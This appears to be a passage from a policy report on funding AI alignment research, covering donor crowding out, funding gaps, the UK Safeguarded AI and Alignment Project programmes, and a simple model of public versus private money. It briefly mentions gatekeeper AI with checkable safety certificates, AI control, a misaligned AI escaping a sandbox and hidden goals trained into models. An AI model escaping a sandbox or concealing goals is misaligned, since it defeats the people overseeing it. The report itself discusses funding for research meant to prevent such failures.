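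Neither study is about alignment, but an independent alignment group looks more like one of the charities than like a university department. Suppose a group wins a public grant of $500,000 a year and its donations fall by 75% of that, or $375,000. It is $125,000 a year better off while the grant lasts. If the government then cancels the grant, the group has $375,000 a year less than it started with until it wins its donors back. Since the charities lost donations mainly by neglecting to ask for them, the group could avoid most of this loss by continuing to raise money even when it doesn't seem to need any.

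There is little sign of crowding out in AI safety so far. Coefficient Giving's spending has grown rapidly as governments entered the field, and private donors joined both NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and AISI's Alignment Project. The growth is probably due more to advances in AI than to public money, and it could hide some crowding out in particular research lines. A donor who sees governments funding robustness testing may sensibly move money to other work without anyone noticing, because the donor's total spending keeps rising.

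Some libertarians would welcome a much smaller public role in any case. An essay in Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online magazine, argues that there is no empirical evidence that research needs government funding. The NIH patent study, however, is evidence of at least some benefit from government funding. The essay's assurance that private money will be available is also hard to accept in a field that lost one of its largest donors in a week.

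### What a gap in funding does to a group

Even a short funding gap can break up a research group. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Wei Yang Tham and colleagues linked university payrolls to US tax and census records to see what happened to staff when a laboratory's only major NIH grant was renewed late. When funding stopped for more than 30 days, the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States rose by three percentage points, or about 40%. Around half of those people appeared to have left the country for good, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Staff who kept working in the US earned 20% less than those in laboratories without a gap.

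These gaps were mostly delays, and many of the laboratories eventually got their money, so a cancellation would presumably do more damage. The effects were largest among students, postdoctoral researchers and other junior staff. An immature research line depends especially on these people because they would be its next supervisors and reviewers.

When researchers leave, some of what they know is lost. The US government learned this when it tried to remake a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. Production had ended in the 1980s, the government had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The effort took $69 million and still fell a year behind schedule. Engineers eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that the original workers had never known about the impurity.

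Theorists should lose less than experimentalists, because a written proof doesn't depend on an unnoticed impurity in a sample. But theorists seldom write down their failures. Someone who has spent five years studying how an idealised reasoner should treat unproved statements knows a dozen approaches that looked promising and why each one failed. A new group would have to rediscover most of that.

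Private organisations can also end a line of research. In 2024 MIRI, which had done more than anyone to establish agent foundations, parted with its agent foundations team as it turned to policy and public communication. It no longer expected the research to produce results in time, a reason many donors would accept. Some of the researchers continued the work elsewhere. A funder that cares about a subject may drop it sooner than an indifferent one, because it keeps reassessing whether the work is worth doing.

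### When a dominant scientist dies

A lost approach can return, and one study suggests what might be holding it back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, 452 of whom died while still active in research. They used similarities between papers to map the small subfields in which each of the 452 had worked, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

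After the scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, so they were bringing in new ideas and not just replacing the lost work.

Few of the dead scientists had been journal editors or members of NIH panels, who could block outsiders directly. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. They were also slower to enter fields where the dead scientist's former collaborators were close-knit or controlled grants and journals.

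This finding raises a problem for both sides of the argument about alignment. Wentworth wants a small community of highly competent people to set the field's standards, but outsiders in the study were most reluctant to enter small communities with respected leaders. A public programme can create the same problem if its first grant winners become its reviewers and then train the next generation. However, the 8% increase is fairly modest, and the study covers biology and medicine, where new entrants need laboratories. An outsider with a new idea about alignment theory can post it online, although getting paid to continue the work is harder.

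### Which lines have only one or two funders

The number of funders in a field can be misleading if one of them is much larger than the rest. A common correction is to square each funder's share of the total, add up the squares and divide one by the result. Four equal funders count as four by this measure. The six private funders whose 2026 figures appear earlier in this report count as about 2.6, because Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of their money.

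Funders that look separate can also depend on the same source of money. Participants in Wentworth's thread estimated that between 40% and two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, although the fund looked like the obvious alternative for individuals. It made 135 AI safety grants in 2022, more than twice as many as Open Philanthropy, with a median of $19,000. Someone from FAR, now FAR.AI, warned in the thread that this lack of diversity was unhealthy, although the fund made its decisions fairly independently. A grant from the fund was supporting Wentworth's own research at the time.

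Interpretability is much safer today because it could lose any one of its backers, which include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, AI Forge and the AI companies' own research teams, and still continue. Military and civilian agencies support robustness testing, as do companies. Theoretical alignment has more money than it used to, but Resolution depends heavily on a single foundation. Agent foundations has no government programme and no company that needs its results, so its researchers rely on a few private funders who mostly know one another and read the same forums. People with similar views often lose interest at the same time, and if these funders do, having three of them will not protect the field much better than having one.

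Another funder could support ten agent foundations researchers for $2.5 million a year, assuming each costs $250,000 including overheads. That is about 0.25% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. The new money would help most if it came from someone who doesn't take advice from the existing funders.

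## Two British programmes designed to fund unusual work

Many complaints about public funding are about officials and reviewers who don't know the subject. Britain has tried giving the decisions to experts in the field. ARIA gave one programme director £59 million for Safeguarded AI, and AISI ran the competition for its Alignment Project itself, with alignment researchers helping applicants. If public money can support immature lines of research anywhere, it should be able to in these two programmes.

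### What Safeguarded AI set out to guarantee

The first director, David Dalrymple, is a software engineer who had spent years on mathematical approaches to reliable AI. He wanted people to be able to use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The original plan, described in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. It would have worked roughly like this:

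1. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They write a specification of which outcomes are acceptable.
3. An AI system proposes a plan, along with a certificate, which is a piece of mathematics showing that the plan meets the specification within the model.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the plan goes ahead only if it passes.

A specification can limit how much risk the plan adds compared with doing nothing. With an invented limit of one in a million, it would be:

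P(blackout with the plan) − P(blackout if the AI does nothing) ≤ 0.000001

The method relies on certificates that are much easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as a system settles down. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation from its target frequency every second. The square of the deviation is then a Lyapunov function, because it falls to a quarter of its value each second from any starting point. A checker only has to confirm that fall to show that the deviation dies away. For a real grid, an AI system would have to search for such a function, but it wouldn't need to be trustworthy, because a bad certificate would fail the check.

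A plan could still pass every check and cause a blackout if the model left out ice on the power lines. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that trust shifts to the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. The method would also be very hard to extend to a general chatbot, since nobody can write a specification for good advice. Dalrymple's plan was therefore closer to AI control in Greenblatt's sense than to giving AI systems the right goals.

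The theory was the most unusual part of the programme, which paid researchers to look for a single mathematical language that could describe power grids, supply chains and neural networks. The research drew on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. An ordinary review panel would probably have wanted to see a working example first.

ARIA's directors typically serve for three years and may serve two more. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the deadline forces them to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones.

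### Two changes of plan

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one non-profit to develop the programme's machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a first phase that paid up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the competition. The last four or five leading models had all done better than he expected, and he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had wanted the non-profit to develop. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision. The £18 million went to the part of the programme that builds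 mathematical tools.

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy and clinical trials, and turned to cybersecurity instead. ARIA had based the original plan on the assumption that the most dangerous AI systems might never become openly available, in which case people could have accessed them through gatekeepers. It concluded that this assumption was false. Ammann adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to emerge in time.

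By the end of April, Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before it began, took over as director.

The first change looks like good management. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well so far. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. With an ordinary grant, the non-profit would probably have spent two years building specialised systems that general-purpose models would then have overtaken.

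Moving quickly also had drawbacks. The competing teams had spent months on proposals that nobody would judge, and the programme lost its chance to create a new independent organisation that would outlast it. NASA's search of nearby stars survived because such an organisation already existed.

The second change is harder to defend as adaptation. In 2024 the programme was meant to help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Now it aims to have fleets of AI agents verify critical software and infrastructure. Ammann argues that this work has become urgent because AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous. That is a good reason to do it, and secure software might also make it harder for a misaligned AI to escape from a sandbox. But a verified firewall does not change an AI system's goals. Ammann lists it as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably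 steerable through 2030, so the programme now depends partly on other people's alignment research.

Cybersecurity also has an agreed test, which gatekeepers lacked. In DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by experts, even on a manned helicopter. ARIA now invites teams to build security software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it. The Department of Energy similarly shifted money from atomically precise manufacturing to microelectronics, but the people running ARIA's programme chose their change, and there is no sign that a politician or a review panel demanded it.

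The theorists kept their contracts, and the tools budget that pays for their work grew. But Ammann reported in May 2026 that it was fully committed, so a mathematician with a new idea for guaranteeing AI safety can't currently apply. ARIA's system protected some very strange mathematics, probably better than a panel would have, but the programme's original safety aim mostly disappeared.

### From 800 applications to 60 projects

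AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to universities, non-profits and companies worldwide. Applicants first sent a form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. AISI received more than 800 of these applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60.

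AISI's overall success rate was about 7.5%, roughly half that of Horizon Europe. But nearly nine in ten applicants were rejected at the first stage, after writing no more than 1,200 words, so they lost far less time than the Australian medical researchers did. Of those who reached the second stage, 59% won an award.

Because so many applications were rejected at the first stage, a lot depended on who read the forms and how carefully. AISI's timetable allowed one week for this stage. If every applicant used the full word limit, the forms came to nearly a million words, so AISI had probably expected far fewer applications.

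AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed fairly ordinary criteria: whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A feasible proposal needed clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, which researchers often can't provide when a line of research is still immature.

More unusually, AISI assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", an expert who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A separate panel then assessed it, so nobody judged a proposal they had helped to write. An unfamiliar idea has a much better chance with this arrangement than with a written review, because the applicant can find out what the expert has misunderstood and explain it.

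AISI also made it easy for outsiders to see where they might fit. *Our priority research areas* groups AISI's questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. One question for economists was whether robust mechanism design, which Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris had written about in 2005, could help test safety measures against AI systems with unknown abilities. Bergemann and Morris applied and won a grant. AISI welcomed projects outside the list, though the list reflected its staff's interests. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many questions concern scalable oversight because AISI's teams and collaborators had worked on it.

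Small groups still need cash in hand, because AISI pays monthly in arrears, after milestone reports, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A group that spends £60,000 a month and receives its first payment at the end of the second month would need £120,000, half of what it would need under Innovate UK's quarterly payments.

### How companies and private funders shared the cost

The fund started with about £15 million and had grown to £27 million by the time AISI announced the winners. AISI lists 16 backers, including itself, two other British public bodies, Canadian and Australian partners, foundations, venture funds and four large technology companies. Amazon contributed £5 million in cloud computing credits at launch, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). AISI's announcement gives no full breakdown by funder, so it isn't clear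 how much of the money is public.

This was a large sum for alignment research in the narrow sense. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, a much narrower category than its total spending on AI safety.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch. At the average of £450,000 per project, that would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection and only let AISI fund more projects that it had already vetted. However, the rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could have refused to pay for research it disliked, though there is no evidence that any did.

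AISI also depends on some of these companies for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share new models for testing and relies on their goodwill. If AISI fell out with one of them, it could lose both a funder and access to that company's models.

Having 16 backers also gives applicants less choice than it seems to. Applicants could reach all 16 with one short form, but if AISI rejected them at the first stage, they lost the chance of funding from the whole group.

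### How unusual the winning projects were

AISI described three winning projects to show the range of its portfolio, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more.

| Project | Led from | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a non-profit | An AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses, with a checker trained to have as little agency as possible |
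| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Yale, MIT | Rules and incentives for AI systems, including what they should remember or forget |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Stanford | Training methods whose results are easier to predict |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | How training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk |
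| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | The data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences |

By the rule used earlier for NSF's awards, at least four of these projects concern misalignment, and arguably all five do, compared with only one of NSF's 11 first-round projects. The main reason is surely that AISI's call for proposals was more specific. AISI asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A control engineer would have found it hard to present work on autopilots as an answer to either question.

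Theoretical work clearly had a fair chance of funding. NSF could easily reject a project like Benjamin Van Roy's mathematical model of misalignment for lack of preliminary data. Two of AISI's seven advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the project's interest in provable guarantees. But five projects, three of them chosen for publicity, can't show what share of the 60 was theoretical. None of the five is on agent foundations, although Van Roy's comes fairly close.

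The funded researchers were less unusual than the questions they studied. Apart from LawZero, all the projects in the table come from leading American universities, and several of the researchers are applying tools they already use. This resembles what happened at NSF, except that AISI's staff could judge whether the tools were relevant to alignment.

The Alignment Project funded LawZero, whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the project's advisory board. In 2024 he was also named scientific director of Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, which is one of the Alignment Project's backers. The field is so small that a funder seeking expert advice will often end up funding its advisers. Nothing suggests that Bengio took part in choosing LawZero's proposal, and the advisers' stated job is to guide the fund's general direction.

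In their Stanford project on training methods, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli hope that predictable training will let developers steer models towards aligned behaviour, but they will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. The project is a small example of how public alignment money could help make AI more capable, as Wentworth worried it would, even when specialists choose the projects.

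### The late announcement and the missing second round

AISI planned to tell applicants the result between 5 and 19 November 2025, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. The public announcement came 13 to 15 weeks after those dates, on 20 February 2026, as an AI summit in India was ending (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

Applicants may have heard well before then, because governments tend to save good news for summits. Some awards may also have waited for OpenAI's money. Even if nobody heard until February, the wait from the deadline was 5.4 months, about a month shorter than the average at NSF or the median for UKRI grants on topics that applicants choose.

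In February AISI and the government both promised a second round for that summer, but it did not happen. AISI later updated *The Alignment Project* to say that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run further academic grant programmes. AISI gave no reason and has not said there what the new grants will cover or when they will open.

Staff departures to Resolution are one plausible explanation. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* its launch in June, around the time the second round was due. One of its founders, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The timing fits, but no public statement connects the two events.

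Money could also have been a factor. AISI's planned budget was due to fall in 2026/27, and the Treasury didn't announce the increase until October. AISI may also have wanted to see how the first 60 projects went before choosing more.

The gap matters to researchers, whatever the reason for it. Someone who narrowly missed an award in 2025 and spent the following months improving the proposal for a summer deadline has had nowhere at AISI to send it. The Alignment Project has held only one round so far, and students need repeated rounds to plan careers around a field.

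### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, used a more traditional process. AISI ran it with two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. The scheme covered how society can cope with the risks of AI, and AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited work on topics such as misinformation, critical infrastructure and changes in the labour market.

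| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Peer review and sift, then an expert panel | Short form, four weeks with a sponsor, then a separate panel |
| Applicants | UK-based, with foreign partners allowed | Worldwide |
| Usual maximum | £200,000 for 12 months | £1 million |
| Awards | 20 | 60 |
| Funding | £4 million at first, £8.5 million planned | £27 million |

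The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) announced the scheme in May 2024. AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* gives 5 February 2025 as the planned start date for projects, about eight and a half months later. That is not very fast, but some of that time passed before applications opened, so it isn't a fair measure of the reviewers' speed. The scheme saved applicants some work by not asking for a detailed budget.

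The research councils could fund some unconventional work too. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* reports that one grant went to Adel Bibi, a machine learning researcher, to study the safety of AI agents that operate computers, a topic close to the concerns of many alignment researchers. The two schemes had different subjects and budgets, so comparing their winners can't show which selection method works better for unusual ideas.

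After this first scheme, AISI ran both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project with its own research sponsors. It evidently thought its staff could improve the selection, and for alignment proposals it was probably right.

### What happens when the experts leave

Few public funders could copy the Alignment Project, because few employ alignment researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than companies do, and it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. But only some of them work on alignment, and a private organisation can hire away a small team all at once.

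That is roughly what happened. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and that AISI had been his favourite job so far. He apparently didn't leave because he was dissatisfied with government, so better management might not have kept him. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

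*Resolution (fka Sequent)* describes plans for several theoretical and experimental approaches. Any of them could fail, but Resolution's founders may get more done there than they could in a government department, so the field itself may have lost nothing. The loss falls on AISI and its grantees. AISI can keep paying for 60 projects without the people who selected them, but it may find it harder to keep offering grantees regular access to an alignment expert.

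ARIA coped better with the loss of its expert, because Ammann already knew the programme and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. ARIA's top leadership also changed. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA, became chief executive. Matt Clifford, the founding chair, resigned in September 2026 after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Safeguarded AI was lucky that Fisher had worked on formal verification, because a chief executive with other interests could have questioned its spending on category theory.

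The programme will end in late 2027 in any case. ARIA's next group of directors starts in May 2027, and unless one of them wants to continue the work, the programme's theorists will soon need another funder.

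## Weighing an early handover against waiting

People who want governments to spend much more on alignment would say that programmes such as Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project have been too small and too short, and that waiting for the field to mature could waste the most important years.

### The case for public money now

Governments can spend far more than donors have so far. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) proposed a Global Alignment Fund backed by governments. Fox estimated that worldwide spending on alignment, including by companies, was less than $400 million a year. If the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes added 1% of their public research budgets to that total, it would rise almost tenfold.

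Private funding has grown so much since then that the multiple is out of date. Fox's fund would add roughly $3.5 billion a year, which would still nearly triple this year's private total of about $1.8 billion.

Fox also argued that the fund would be useful even if it failed, because if a large, serious effort made no progress, politicians would learn that alignment may not be solvable in time and could act on that. But they would learn this only if the money went to alignment. NSF's first round had ten projects on reliability and one on misalignment. Even if all of them succeeded or all of them failed, people might learn little about alignment.

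The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes a smaller and more detailed proposal. It would enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The enlarged center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Technical researchers, including people working on alignment and interpretability, would make up 40–60% of the staff. Since they would be on the government's payroll, they wouldn't need to win a grant every few years.

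The best argument for early public money may be that it could train more researchers. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* describes the same shortage of experienced researchers. Yet Resolution's founders don't currently plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring, and they worry that this will hurt younger researchers. Training such people is partly what universities are for, and governments already pay for much of it. A public programme of doctoral and postdoctoral posts would fill this gap left by the largest private alignment grant so far.

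Advocates also appeal to legitimacy. The AI Security Institute says on its website that governments have "a critical role to play" in making advanced AI safe. Alignment researchers have to choose whose intentions a system should follow, and voters can remove a government but not the board of a foundation. Private donors can also be a political liability. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes how a former White House official attacked the charitable priorities of people at Anthropic as "insane beliefs". Such attacks can harm a field that depends on a few donors, though government funding can also change after an election.

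Time is also short. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* compares alignment to solar power, which fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 now after decades of research investment. The comparison fits robustness research better than agent foundations, because solar engineers always had an agreed measure of progress, dollars per watt.

Some people who want urgent public action don't trust ordinary public funding to deliver it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for a huge government effort but warned readers not to count on "the normal channels of government". If there is very little time, a seven-month wait for a grant is a serious problem. So urgency is a much stronger argument for fast public funding, like ARIA's, than for another NSF competition.

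### When the private money comes from AI companies

Fox's argument from larger sums is now weaker. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching donations at about $144 billion. Olson values the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

Suppose the Anthropic shares paid out 5% a year, roughly the minimum for most American private foundations, and a tenth of that went to AI safety. That would be $720 million a year, more than four times the top running cost of the enlarged government centre. But nobody has promised AI safety a tenth, and Anthropic's only detailed example of what its fund might do concerns workers who lose out because of AI.

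The money is also uncertain. The same shares had been worth about $156 billion four days earlier, and the drop in their value was 12 times Coefficient Giving's planned AI safety spending for the year. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged another $112 billion, valued at the price when the company went public, but the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable".

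The argument that public funders can offer larger sums has weakened, but the argument that they are more independent has become stronger. A researcher who showed that alignment is much harder than AI companies admit could reduce the value of the company shares that fund the research. Many donors would want that result published anyway, and some will sell their shares and invest in something else, but it is still awkward for a whole field to depend on money that its own findings could reduce.

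Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly for this reason. They wrote, "We might need to yell," meaning that they could be louder from outside if they found only obstacles. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Theoretical research with no commercial value needs another funder.

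Public money is only partly independent of companies, which helped choose AI Forge's research challenges and contributed to AISI's Alignment Project. But a government can pay for research that would hurt a company's share price, because the fall would not reduce the government's own budget.

### A model of one research line

Whether public money helps a research line depends heavily on what private donors do next. The following model is this reference's own illustration, and all of its inputs are assumptions. It covers one research line for one year:

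- **P** is what private funders spend before public money arrives.
- **M** is what public funders add.
- **s** is the share of M that is as useful as private spending.
- **w** is what private funders withdraw in response.
- **d** is the fraction of the remaining private work's value lost to dilution.

Public money helps the line if

sM > w + d(P − w)

With P = 100, M = 50, s = 0.3 and d = 0.05, public money adds 15 and dilution removes 5 if no donor leaves, so the line gains 10. If donors withdraw 40, dilution removes only 3 because less private work is left to dilute, but the line loses 28 overall.

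With these inputs, the line can lose about 10.5 of its private money, or about 21 cents for each public dollar, before public funding does more harm than good. If donors withdrew 75 cents per public dollar, as they did from the charities that Andreoni and Payne studied, the line would lose about 26. If donors instead added four cents, as nonprofits did for university research, it would gain about 12.

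The result also depends on s. With no withdrawal, a tenth of the public money has to be useful for the line to break even, which is Wentworth's upper estimate for a large injection of public money. The useful share of NSF's first round would be about the same if only its one misalignment project counted, but it is too harsh to treat the reliability work as worthless. The Alignment Project's useful share would surely be much higher.

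Donors who leave a research line may keep funding the field. If the 40 they withdrew went to other alignment research that was just as useful, the original line would still lose 28, but alignment research as a whole would gain 12. A funder's decision can therefore help the field while badly hurting the people it stops funding. The field loses more if the abandoned line was the only one addressing a particular problem.

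### If the public programme ends

A programme may also end before donors come back. Suppose it pays out in its first year and then has a 10% chance of ending each year. Over five years, it would pay out in about 82% of the years on average, so the expected benefit is 0.82 × sM. The table assumes that donors who left stay away for the full five years and that dilution lasts just as long.

| Yearly chance that the programme ends | No withdrawal | 10 withdrawn | 40 withdrawn |
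|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | +0.5 | −28 |
| 10% | +7.3 | −2.2 | −30.7 |
| 30% | +3.3 | −6.2 | −34.7 |

The figures are average gains or losses per year. If no donor leaves, public money is worth having even when it is very unreliable. But a small withdrawal by donors that is harmless under a permanent programme causes a loss once the programme has a 10% chance of ending each year.

The chance that a special programme will end is probably higher than 10%. NSF cancelled about 5% of its running grants in 2025, but programmes often end because officials don't repeat them. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had two funding rounds, and the Alignment Project has had one.

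American research budgets may also shrink. The White House has asked for $4.0 billion for NSF in 2027, compared with about $8.8 billion in each of the previous two years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Congress refused a similar request the year before, so a cut of that size is far from certain. But the government's chief science adviser expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

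### What waiting costs

Waiting makes sense if it improves what the public money buys. Suppose two more years of private funding would give a research line agreed tests and more reviewers, raising s from 0.3 to 0.5. The yearly gain would then be 20 instead of 10, assuming no donor leaves and the programme doesn't end.

If society needs the results within three years, starting now gains 30 in total and waiting gains 20. The two are equal at four years, and over ten years starting now gains 100 while waiting gains 160. Someone who expects AI systems that people can't correct to arrive by 2029 should therefore want public money now, even if it is spent badly, while someone who expects them in the 2040s should be willing to wait.

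This comparison assumes that an early start would lock in the lower value of 0.3. Without that assumption, a government could start now, gain 10 a year for two years and then gain the same 20 a year as if it had waited. Starting now would then be better no matter how much time society has. So the case for delay depends on early mistakes being hard to reverse, for example because the first grant winners become the next reviewers.

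Some alignment researchers accept that early awards shape later ones, but see this as a reason for serious groups to apply immediately, before weaker applicants shape officials' idea of a good proposal. They expect governments to start funding AI safety soon whatever the field wants. Applying early is sensible if the money is coming anyway, but the argument is a weaker reason to lobby for a new programme, because good applicants can't do much about a badly written call for proposals.

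Coefficient Giving gives another reason to hurry: organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. That would make waiting less attractive, though the same reasoning applies just as much to private money.

### Four research lines compared

The case for a handover differs greatly between research lines. The number of papers that the three main machine learning conferences have accepted on each line is one rough guide to how many reviewers a public funder could find. The counts below cover 2019 to mid-2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the smaller counts are particularly uncertain.

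| Research line | Test of success | Conference papers | Other sources of money | Risk from an early handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Agreed attacks and scores | 298 | Companies, military and civilian agencies | Low |
| Interpretability | Partial: some practical tasks | 657 | Companies, foundations, AI Forge | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Partial: later behaviour can confirm or refute a result | 55, on dangerous capabilities | Foundations, companies, safety institutes | Low for permanent staff, higher for slow grants |
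| Agent foundations | None agreed | 27 | A few private donors | High |

Robustness research can move to public funding with little risk, because reviewers can judge the proposals and other agencies may continue if one stops paying. A private donor who stops funding this research probably does it little harm and can spend the money on more neglected work.

Interpretability has by far the most possible reviewers of the four, but its researchers are still changing their minds about what success means. Some want a complete account of how a neural network works and have no obvious way to tell when they have finished, while others do what *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* calls pragmatic interpretability and can check whether a tool detects a hidden goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Public funders could take on the practical work now, especially because companies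 are unlikely to abandon it. Private donors should be slower to leave the more ambitious work, because a panel that can score practical tools will find it easier to fund those instead.

The case for public funding is unusually strong for evaluations, because a company that pays for tests of its own model has an interest in the results, and governments need reliable results for their own decisions. A good evaluation also has to predict what a model will do outside the test, which researchers can check once people start using the model. But a test written for this year's models may be useless by the time a grant arrives. Permanent staff at a government centre could respond much faster. Private money is still useful because the evaluations it funds don't depend on a government staying interested. For example, Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research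 group that tracks what AI can do.

Agent foundations is the hardest case. The 27 papers probably understate the work being done, because much of it appears on forums, but NSF would look for reviewers at conferences. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 people doing technical AI safety research full-time, and lists only ten staff for MIRI's former agent foundations group. For a group that small, one donor's decision can matter more than anything a public funder does.

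In the model, public money would still help this small line of research even if every private donor left, as long as sM was greater than P. Ten researchers cost about $2.5 million a year, so a $10 million programme with s = 0.3 would produce $3 million of useful work and more than replace them. But sceptical reviewers might push s down to 0.1 or lower, and the programme would then need to spend at least $25 million to do the same. Even if it succeeded, the whole line would depend on one agency.

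Resolution may be a safer place for some of this work. Its founders say they are excited about agent foundations, among other areas, but what they fund will depend on which research directors they recruit.

### Keeping private donors in place

In the model, most of the damage comes from private donors withdrawing, so the most valuable safeguard is for them to promise to stay for a fixed period after public money arrives. For example, a donor could agree to keep funding a line of research for four years and to cut its support by no more than 20 cents for each public dollar. If the programme has a 10% chance of ending each year, the break-even figure falls to about 15 cents, so a cautious donor would choose a lower limit.

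Private funders already commit money for two or three years at a time. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Funders could also set a condition about public money.

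Public and private funders also share the cost of whole institutes, such as one that uses AI in astronomy, which NSF and the Simons Foundation jointly support. None of these examples tests the safeguard, because no known alignment grant requires a donor to keep funding the work after a government begins to fund it. An overly rigid rule could also keep private money in robustness research that no longer needs it.

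Having several private funders, as FAR.AI does, would help as well. Resolution hopes to add others to its single backer once it has results.

### Reserved money for unconventional work

A public programme could also set aside part of its budget for work that its ordinary reviewers would reject. If its budget were $50 million a year, a 5% reserve would pay for ten agent foundations researchers.

Public funders in other fields do something similar. The NIH Director's Pioneer Award pays up to $700,000 a year for five years and doesn't require a detailed research plan. ARIA funds "opportunity seeds" separately from its main programmes, according to its *Funded projects*. The astronomy institute CosmicAI runs its own competition for novel projects, according to its *Call for Seed Funding Proposals*.

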